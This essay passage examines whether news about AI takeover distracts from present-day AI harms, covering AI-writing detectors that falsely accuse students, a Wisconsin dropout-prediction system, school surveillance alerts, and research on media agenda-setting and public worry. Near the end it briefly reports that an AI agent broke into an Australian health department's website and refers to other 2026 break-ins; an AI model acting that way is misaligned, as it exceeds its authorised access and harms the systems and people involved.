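Many universities use software that estimates whether a machine wrote an essay, because they fear that students are handing in a chatbot's work. Many detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. People writing in a second language often do the same. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through seven detectors. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely made that mistake with essays by American eighth-graders.

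Turnitin, whose AI detector many universities have used, says the tool wrongly flags only 1 or 2 per cent of human writing. Even a low rate produces many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector catches 80 of those. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 900 human-written essays, nine of the 89 students it flags are innocent. If it flags 4 per cent, 36 of 116 are innocent, almost a third.

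Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) estimated that the detector had probably flagged about 1,485 pieces of human work in a single term. This figure is 1 per cent of the 148,547 pieces the detector checked, and it is somewhat too high if AI wrote some of them. Davis also reports that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence except the detector. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university put them through a hearing without adequate evidence.

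Some students have gone to court. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that Adelphi University found a student guilty of misconduct after Turnitin scored his essay as 100 per cent AI-generated, and that he later won his case. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that another student cannot sue under a pseudonym. Students who contest such findings in court may therefore have to use their own names, which gives others a reason to keep quiet.

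Lecturers have a problem too, because they can have good reason to believe that many students cheated with AI and still have no fair way to punish any of them. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a class of 86 whose professor publicly concluded that at least 50 students had used AI in the midterm exam. Twenty-seven of the 86 dropped the course or skipped the final, and the other 59 averaged about 49. Their midterm and final marks correlated at just 0.06, so a student who did well in one was hardly more likely to do well in the other. Widespread cheating would produce that pattern, but so could other things, and nobody can tell from the marks which students cheated.

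Universities have been dropping AI detectors. In an August 2023 announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Vanderbilt estimated that the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 papers in a year. Waterloo followed in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English, according to University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) attributes the university's decision to new contract terms. Capilano University (2026), which had never enabled the detector, gave up its whole Turnitin licence in April, partly because of budget cuts. In a forum post on Washington State's cancellation, a faculty member complained that it came without warning mid-semester and left instructors on online and writing-heavy courses with too little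 support.

### Pupils marked as risks

For about a decade, Wisconsin's education department has used software to predict which pupils will fail to finish high school on time. The software was trained on earlier pupils' records, including their test scores, discipline, family income and race, so a child's score depends partly on what happened to similar children years before. In April 2023 Todd Feathers of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that nearly three-quarters of its predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. The department had found in 2021 that these false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black pupils than for white pupils, but it hadn't told the schools.

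A false alarm does little harm if it only brings a pupil extra help. It could do more harm if it leads teachers to expect less of the pupil, but nobody has measured whether that happened in Wisconsin. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied nearly ten years of the state's data and found that the system ranked pupils' risk accurately. They couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They also calculated that the state could direct help about as well using only pupils' schools and districts.

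Surveillance software can cause more immediate harm. Gaggle scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on records it had obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, including more than 200 from homework. Officials thought the other 400 or so were worth attention, and educators who use such software say it has saved lives.

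In October 2025 a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County mistook a 16-year-old's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't see the cancellation and asked for help, so software and human error both contributed to the incident. The boy described what happened to local television, and the story was national news within days. Local politicians called for a review, while the superintendent defended the system.

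### Thousands of schools and slow damage

The main alternative to takeover stories as an explanation for the neglect of AI harms in education is that these harms are scattered and often slow. The United States has about 13,000 school districts, most of which choose their own software, and nobody has to collect their mistakes in one place. Senate staff could learn a great deal about nursing care by asking three insurers for documents, but they would have to ask thousands of districts to learn as much about school surveillance. Findings about AI detectors were slow to spread for the same reason. Vanderbilt published its conclusion in 2023 and Waterloo reached much the same one in 2025, while other universities went on accusing students in the meantime.

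Damage to learning is even harder to see, and Strömberg and colleagues explain why each group in the Chinese county they studied could have missed it. By June 2024 AI had lowered the average exam mark across all pupils by only 3.4 per cent, because few had started using it. A year later the figure was 9.9 per cent. A teacher usually sees a pupil's marks in one subject, where large drops happen fairly often for other reasons. Parents see every subject, but homework marks, which used to show them when a child was falling behind, now misled them because these pupils' marks were going up.

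If harms are discovered late because they are scattered and slow, sudden harms to one person should come out quickly, and gradual harms should come out only when somebody assembles a large set of records. The cases fit this well. The handcuffed boy was in the news within days. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector four months after its launch, during the first big argument about extinction. The learning losses in China took more than three years to come out, and came out because one education bureau held records on 90 per cent of the county's secondary pupils. Wisconsin's false alarms went unreported for about a decade, nearly all of it before the takeover scare of 2023, and Feathers published his investigation between the open letter and the extinction statement.

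This doesn't completely rule out the possibility that takeover stories distract from harms in education, since Feathers is a technology reporter whose editor could have assigned him a story about extinction instead. The economists and education officials behind the Chinese study had no such obvious alternative.

### September 2026

By the time Coxon resigned, the harm to learning was no longer obscure. The *New York Times* ran a long article on MIT's report on 15 September, a week after his resignation. The Straits Times (2026) in Singapore and The Star (2026) in Malaysia republished it under the headline *An MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender'*. The Star's page also linked to a story headed "AI safety takes centre stage". On 24 September, Carapezza (2026) asked in *‘Cognitive surrender’*, published by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, whether college students who use AI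 are really learning.

Institutions were also restricting AI and digital devices. The South Korean reporter 정 (2026) wrote in *AI 쓰다 스스로 생각 안 해"⋯MIT, '인지적 항복' 경고* that New York City had sharply restricted AI use up to eighth grade and that Los Angeles had in effect banned pupils from using chatbots. The University of Chicago's law school had banned phones, tablets and laptops from first-year classes earlier in the year.

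The coverage of schools and universities is further evidence against Marcetic's claim that people were forgetting present-day harms. But much of it came from one university's report and one newspaper's article, so it shows how widely the subject spread rather than how many reporters were investigating it. The extinction scare may even have increased this coverage. The committee dated its report 13 August, and the wave of articles came a month later, when the scare had made AI the main subject of conversation. The start of the academic year could equally explain the timing.

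AI takeover stories may distract less from harms in education than from those in medicine, because many newspapers have reporters who cover only schools and universities. Most of the four reporters on the *Times* article have that role. They were unlikely to spend that week on superintelligence, although their work still had to compete for front-page space. Millions of parents can also watch a child use a chatbot at home, whereas hardly anyone can watch an insurer's software at work.

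Students whom software has misjudged gained much less from this attention. MIT's committee also wrote that detectors were "quite unreliable" and that students feared false accusations, but "cognitive surrender" made the headlines. Alarm about students who let AI think for them may even make things worse for those who don't, since a professor who believes the whole class is cheating has more reason to want a detector. Worry about cheating is at least as likely to be drawing attention away from wrongly accused students as worry about extinction is.

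## What the press covers when takeover stories surge

Research on agenda-setting began with a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. They ranked five election issues by how prominently the media covered them and again by how important voters thought they were, and found that the two rankings largely agreed. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) summarise the conclusion that the press has more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues.

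Walgrave and Van Aelst report that studies worldwide have since found firm correlations between media and public priorities. Such correlations could also arise because editors follow their readers' interests, but Swedish researchers found that heavily covered issues came to seem more important over time, while issues low on the media's agenda showed no such effect. If coverage of AI works the same way, a few articles about a hospital's algorithm may make little impression on the public, whether or not takeover stories are surging.

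### Whether attention has a fixed total

Agenda-setting distracts the public only if a new issue pushes out an old one. Hilgartner and Bosk argued in 1988 that newspapers, parliaments and other public arenas have limited "carrying capacities", so social problems compete for a place in them and need sustained drama to stay there. Slow harms to patients and pupils would do badly in such a competition.

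In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) developed a zero-sum theory in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had room for seven or eight. Zhu called this limited time and space a constant "news-pie" and thought the audience's capacity was even harder to expand.

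In Zhu's model, news about an issue recruits people who were worried about something else, while news about rival issues draws some of its own worriers away:

change in concern = b × (coverage of the issue × concern about rivals) − c × (coverage of rivals × concern about the issue)

The coverage and concern on the right side of the equation are from the previous week, and b and c measure how strongly news shifts people's concern. Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls from 1990 and 1991, using the budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. As the theory predicts, news about the deficit and the war each drew concern away from the other. But news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war. Zhu also cites a study in which coverage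 of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

AI's dangers may be more like those diseases than like a war and a deficit, since a reporter writing about a runaway AI agent can easily mention a faulty medical chatbot too. Zhu's test was also fairly weak, because it relied on 16 polls, filled in the missing weeks with straight lines between them, and measured what people worried about rather than which stories editors dropped.

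Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied a much longer period, using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 in which Americans named the country's most important problem. Peng (2023) describes the public agenda as "essentially competitive", with no change over time in the balance between competition and cooperation. The poll question creates some of this competition, since someone who names a war may still be worried about jobs. Zhu responds that people allowed to list as many problems as they like still name no more than four or five on average.

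Even if people can hold only five issues in mind, "AI" might be one of them, and it would include both takeover and hospital software. Competition between AI and inflation for public attention doesn't show that one AI danger competes with another.

The press can also greatly expand its coverage of AI. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10 per cent of stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, after a surge in 2025. About 2 per cent mentioned climate change. Richards and colleagues worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the climate. These figures are consistent with that worry, but they don't show that AI caused the neglect of climate change.

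### How much AI news is about takeover

In the years researchers have studied, takeover stories made up a small share of AI news, much smaller than the share about present-day harms. However, none of these studies separately counts coverage of harm to patients or pupils. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small.

The newest count, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to keywords. North American articles about AI emphasized risk, greed and bias, while those from the other regions focused more on progress and cooperation.

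But North American news was negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated that an article there had a 33 per cent chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41 per cent chance if it wasn't. After they allowed for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary morals about AI shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. They didn't separate fear of takeover from other reasons for caution, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from takeover stories.

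They also found that North American coverage of AI in healthcare was generally positive. Newspapers' tendency to present medical AI as good news may be another reason readers hear little about harm to patients. This pattern is old. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) studied 30 years of the *New York Times* and found that fear of losing control of AI and hope for AI in healthcare had both increased in recent years.

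Reporters' choice of sources may contribute to gaps in coverage of present-day harms. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three major American dailies, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures, contrary to critics' fears. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, industry sources tend to lead AI coverage generally. A reporter who speaks only to the company selling a triage program is unlikely to hear about patients who were triaged wrongly.

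Two studies measured the share of coverage given to different kinds of harm. The first, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a language model to classify 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental damage, and 31 per cent misuse by malicious people.

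A further 20 per cent covered AI safety, failures and limitations, but this figure doesn't measure takeover coverage alone. The category includes both human extinction, which right-leaning outlets emphasised, and chatbots with weak safeguards, which left-leaning outlets emphasised. The category closest to harms in clinics and schools is over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, which would include a doctor who accepts a program's output without checking it, or a pupil who can't write without a chatbot. It appeared in only 9.3 per cent of articles across the six countries, less than any other category.

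The same three researchers gave existential risk its own category in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. One article could count towards several categories.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
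| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

About one article in 14 mentioned an existential danger. Right-leaning outlets did so somewhat more often (9.1 per cent) than left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). According to Allaham and colleagues, an earlier study by Roe and Perkins found no sign of strong polarisation in British headlines about AI and ChatGPT in 2023.

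The figures in the table are rough. The language model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human coders, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also left out several categories that the model handled badly, including system failures, which would probably cover a triage program that misjudges patients. These problems could shift the existential share by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap between existential and societal harms.

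The shares are averages over almost three years, which is a more serious limitation for the distraction claim. An average of 7 per cent could mean 7 per cent every month, or 4 per cent in most months and 30 per cent in June 2023. Critics worry about what happens in the months when takeover coverage surges.

Bruinsma and colleagues looked at change over time in Swedish opinion articles published up to October 2023. Three academics read 74 articles that were really about AI and judged that 31 centred on concrete, near-term risks, 11 on hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 on no risk at all. Both kinds of risk article became more common after the release of ChatGPT, and those on near-term risks increased more. If articles on existential risk simply crowded out those on near-term risks, we would expect the near-term articles to become less common. However, the sample is small, and one mathematician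 wrote four of the 11 articles on hypothetical or existential risks.

Two of these articles suggest how spillover could happen. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published one that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, also worked on the study and left the coding of that article to others. If the second article was a reply to the first, a takeover warning prompted an article about AI's present faults, even though that article described such warnings as a distraction.

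News reports show a similar rise in alarm. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the share of AI articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Its method detected words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", which a journalist might use about either extinction or a faulty diagnosis.

Coverage of one present-day harm may also displace coverage of another, so a story about biased hospital software could lose its place in the news to one about deepfakes. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures, many of them from newspapers. According to TIME, its most common subjects before 2023 included driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation, but deepfake videos have since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of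 people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022.

Some scholars had a different impression of the coverage. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI, both threatening and utopian, distract the public. The researchers say they studied experts' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Experts may also remember a few vivid articles about killer machines longer than a hundred about privacy.

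### Share and number

A takeover scare can reduce a subject's share of AI news while increasing its share of all news. Suppose the press publishes 1,000 stories about AI in one month, 10 per cent of them about health. A takeover scare raises the total to 3,000 the next month, and health's share falls to 6 per cent. The number of health stories still rises from 100 to 180.

Stories about AI in health have fallen by two-fifths as a share of AI news. But if the press publishes 100,000 stories in total each month, they have risen from 0.10 to 0.18 per cent of all news, an increase of four-fifths.

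A family like Gene Lokken's needs one reporter to investigate an insurer, so the number of stories about present-day harms matters more to them than those stories' share of AI coverage. The share matters more to a campaigner who wants people to think first of hospital software when they hear "AI".

The number of stories and their share of coverage can also diverge in real figures. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports of harm and near-harm, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including health and child safety, and finds that some are gaining share while others are losing it. A theme that loses share may still be getting more stories than before.

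### Searches and followers in 2023

Erich Grunewald used Google searches to try to estimate what would have happened without the 2023 takeover scare. Searches measure public curiosity rather than press coverage, though the two often move together. He looked at 14 topics connected with present-day harms, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations. None was specifically about medicine or schools.

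Grunewald's causal model assumes that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the other topics. After adjusting for general interest, he counts any remaining link between interest in existential risk and interest in a topic such as copyright as an effect of the first on the second. He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in a topic normally varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations, which he considered a relatively weak effect, would move interest in a topic from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

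| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | 95 per cent interval | Change in interest after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

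For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League (a group that campaigns against biased AI) seem to have gained attention, while copyright and "AI ethics" seem to have lost some. Grunewald concludes that existential risk didn't reduce interest in present harms and mentions copyright as a possible exception, but his figures show that "AI ethics" is a second, smaller one.

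The last column compares the months after the scare with those between ChatGPT's release and the scare. Searches about copyright rose sharply. If the model is right, existential risk drew some attention away from copyright but other causes added much more, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the loss.

Grunewald says plainly that the model isn't accurate. It leaves out events that could affect two topics at once. For example, if artists sued an AI company during a quiet week for extinction news, the resulting interest in copyright could look like an effect of less talk about extinction. The model also allows general interest in AI to raise interest in extinction, but not the reverse. If extinction headlines led people to read about AI in general, and then about biased software, the model would not capture that effect.

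The rise in searches for Bender is also ambiguous. She is one of the best-known critics of extinction talk, so people may have searched for her because of that argument rather than a new interest in discrimination.

Grunewald also counted Twitter followers and found that AI ethics advocates gained them at least as fast during and after the scare as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. This is evidence against the exclusion version of the distraction claim, in which takeover stories displace people who study present harms. But new followers may never read about AI harms in hospitals, and advocates would probably have gained followers in any year when AI was in the news. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the camp that fears extinction, relied on the follower counts only in combination with other evidence, including laws and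 grants.

### A better test

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for September 2026. Simon's figures end that June, and the articles Piper and Pearman studied end two years earlier. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes how Coxon's warning spread through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, but not which other stories it displaced.

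Researchers could look for crowding out by counting stories week by week in many outlets, with separate counts for takeover, AI harm in healthcare, AI harm in education, and everything else. For each outlet they would then estimate:

health stories this week = usual number + b × takeover stories in recent weeks + effect of other health news

A value of −0.1 for b would mean that the outlet publishes one fewer story about harm in healthcare for every ten extra stories about takeover. A positive value would mean spillover. The researchers shouldn't hold the total number of AI stories constant, because each extra takeover story would then have to replace another AI story, and the results would show crowding out whether or not it had happened.

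To test whether takeover stories displace coverage of healthcare harms, the researchers could study surges whose timing has nothing to do with hospitals, such as the one around Coxon's resignation. If outlets that covered the resignation heavily then published fewer stories about healthcare harms than outlets that barely mentioned it, and the two groups' coverage of those harms had previously risen and fallen together, the takeover stories would probably be the cause. For education, the researchers would also need to compare September 2026 with earlier Septembers, since school stories increase at the start of term.

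The effect could be too small to see in one or two newspapers. Suppose 50 outlets together publish about 100 stories a week on AI harm in healthcare. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 10, enough to hide a 5 per cent drop in a single week. Over 16 weeks, the expected total is 1,600 stories, typically give or take about 40 by chance. A 5 per cent drop would be 80 stories, twice that variation, and researchers could probably detect it. Outlets tend to follow the same events, so the real variation would be larger and the study might need more weeks or outlets.

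Most of the data already exists. Simon's source, Media Cloud, covers enough outlets, and the OECD's monitor already labels incidents by industry, including healthcare and education. For a longer period, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, which cover the 2023 scare but not the 2026 one.

Some stories would be hard to classify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website. The OECD's monitor lists a later report about the break-in under government and security, not healthcare, but it could count as a story about loss of control, health, or both. Researchers would need to decide how to classify such stories before seeing the results, and a category for stories that mention both AI takeover and present-day harms would help them measure spillover.

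Weekly counts would also miss investigations that reporters abandoned. To find those, researchers could look for a fall in investigative stories some months after a takeover scare. They could check whether reporters who had covered hospital software or school surveillance had moved to covering AI takeover. They could also ask editors which projects they dropped and why.

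## How takeover stories change what people worry about

Marcetic thinks takeover stories make people forget the harm AI is doing now. Counting the stories doesn't show how readers react to them, but researchers can test the claim by showing such stories to a randomly chosen group and comparing its answers with those of people who weren't shown them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran this test with 10,800 people. Their results mostly support the title of their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, but are more mixed than it suggests.

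### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited different people for each experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present-day dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

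Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people might base this rating on either how probable a harm was or how bad it would be. So in May they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In June they used all three measures.

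Takeover headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5.

If takeover stories distract people from present-day harms, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows the change in those ratings, so a negative number is evidence of distraction.

| Experiment | Rating of present-day harms | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
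|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| June | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| June | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| May | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| June | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would fall below 0.05 by chance, on average. The adjusted P values are higher to allow for this.

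After the adjustment, only one of the seven changes is significant. It is a spillover effect from February, when people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harm.

In May, takeover headlines lowered the perceived impact of present-day harms by 0.42 points, a result that should interest critics. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, but it is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049 would have been. The fall is also plausible, because a biased algorithm may seem less serious when compared with the end of humanity, even to someone who thinks such algorithms are common.

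When Hoes and Gilardi asked about impact again in the June experiment, the rating rose slightly, which counts against this result. The margin of error for each ten-point rating in June, calculated from the P values, was less than 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely for capability, likelihood or impact.

The May and June results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in May were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about present-day harm. In June, everyone was American and rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the gap. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if five takeover headlines do make present-day harms seem less important, the effect is probably small.

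The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated existential and immediate risks about equal in impact, although human extinction would presumably be far worse than job losses. They may not have had extinction in mind, or they may have given a high rating to anything bad.

People thought AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Her conclusion is more careful than the title of the research paper.

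Hoes and Gilardi report no separate result for healthcare or education, so their experiments are weaker evidence about harms to patients and pupils. The present-day harms they discuss are mainly bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. Bias would cover the program that gave sick Black patients low scores, but not an insurer that cuts short an old man's nursing care or a pupil who stops learning mathematics. People may hold on to worries about their own health and children more firmly than worries about misinformation, but nobody has tested this with takeover headlines.

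### What five headlines can't show

The experiments measured opinions after people had read five headlines in one sitting, but in September 2026 a reader might have seen five a day for weeks. Suppose each day's headlines lower a reader's concern about hospital software by 0.05 points out of ten, too little for these experiments to detect. Her concern would fall by 1.5 points in a month if the effect lasted and added up, but would hardly change if it faded overnight. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks to tell which happens.

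The control group had also lived through the takeover scare of 2023. If that scare had already drawn their concern away from present-day harms, five more headlines might have made little difference. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of adding takeover stories to the many already in circulation, but the distraction claim is partly about what people would worry about if there had never been any.

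The experiments also do not show what happens when a takeover story replaces another story, such as one about an insurer's algorithm. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about the insurer's algorithm.

Above all, stated concern is a poor measure of attention, because a survey question about biased software makes people think about biased software. Someone who hasn't thought about it for a month may still rate her concern 8 out of 10 when asked. She could give the same rating after a takeover scare even if she had stopped reading about it and no longer cared how her senator voted on biased software. A better measure would be to have people read takeover stories, offer them a page of articles a week later, and record which ones they open.

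Freire and colleagues accept the Zurich result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but they think it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan made a similar distinction between campaign coalitions and public opinion.

### Whether worry runs out

Psychologists have two theories that predict opposite effects. One, which Elke Weber has applied to climate change, is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so someone who starts to worry about a new danger will worry less about the old ones.

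Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça's *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) compares superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public sympathy than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They argue that the *Terminator* films have given superintelligence a similar charisma, and that people may therefore worry about it more than the evidence justifies and have too little worry left for climate change.

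Agar and Vilaça distinguish worrying more because of new evidence from worrying more for other reasons, such as a frightening film. By that standard, the break-ins of summer 2026 were a legitimate reason to worry more about losing control of AI. Agar and Vilaça offer an argument rather than data, and they allow that total worry might grow. They also point out that some people can worry about one danger while others deal with another.

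The other theory is that worry about one risk spreads to others, which psychologists call affect generalisation. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The story raised their estimates even for unrelated causes. A story about AI killing everyone might likewise make a hospital's software seem more dangerous because the reader is anxious.

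Most of the evidence on the finite pool of worry concerns climate change. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The Covid pandemic was a harder test, because it gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen.

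A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues examined worry and attention separately. People gave less attention to climate change as they gave more to the pandemic, but those who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about climate change. Weber's own research suggests that attention is limited in a way that worry isn't.

If the same is true of AI, each side of the dispute is partly right. Takeover stories would leave people as worried as before about AI in hospitals, as Hoes and Gilardi found, but with less time to read about it. The pandemic is an imperfect guide, though, because it disrupted daily life for months, and Coxon's resignation did that to few people. Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction risk is also more likely to come across an article on medical chatbots than someone reading about a virus is to come across one on melting ice.

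Stories can also help people notice harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people what harm AI might do in healthcare and sorted the answers into 17 types. Among people who had read no story, 79 per cent of answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy.

People who had read a speculative story gave more varied answers than those who had not, and people who had also discussed one gave the most varied answers. Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types, was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with a story and 3.7 with a story and a discussion. These values correspond to an even spread over about five, eight and 13 types of answer. However, the stories were about healthcare AI, and a story about a machine that wipes out humanity might not lead readers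 to think about hospitals.

### Jobs and children before extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

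Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method always ranks something last, so the low ranking doesn't prove that warnings of extinction have no effect. The results also depend on the wording. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Respondents were also predicting what they would do, which is easier than doing it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

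Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they campaign to get the public to demand stricter rules for AI. They also take extinction seriously, and hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to independent audits and safety tests that could also help prevent a catastrophe. Their results suit this strategy, so other researchers should repeat the test. But they had no obvious reason to want the extinction warning to come last, since they fear extinction themselves.

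The ranking counts against the distraction claim, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to use up much of the public's willingness to sign petitions. It counts equally against Merchant's hope that fear of extinction will bring new supporters to the movement against big technology companies. Neither healthcare nor schooling was among the six themes. The closest was children, and focus groups discussing it kept returning to two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

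Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which come closer to measuring attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the extinction statement in May 2023, but were few even then. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of one of the teenagers, 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then.

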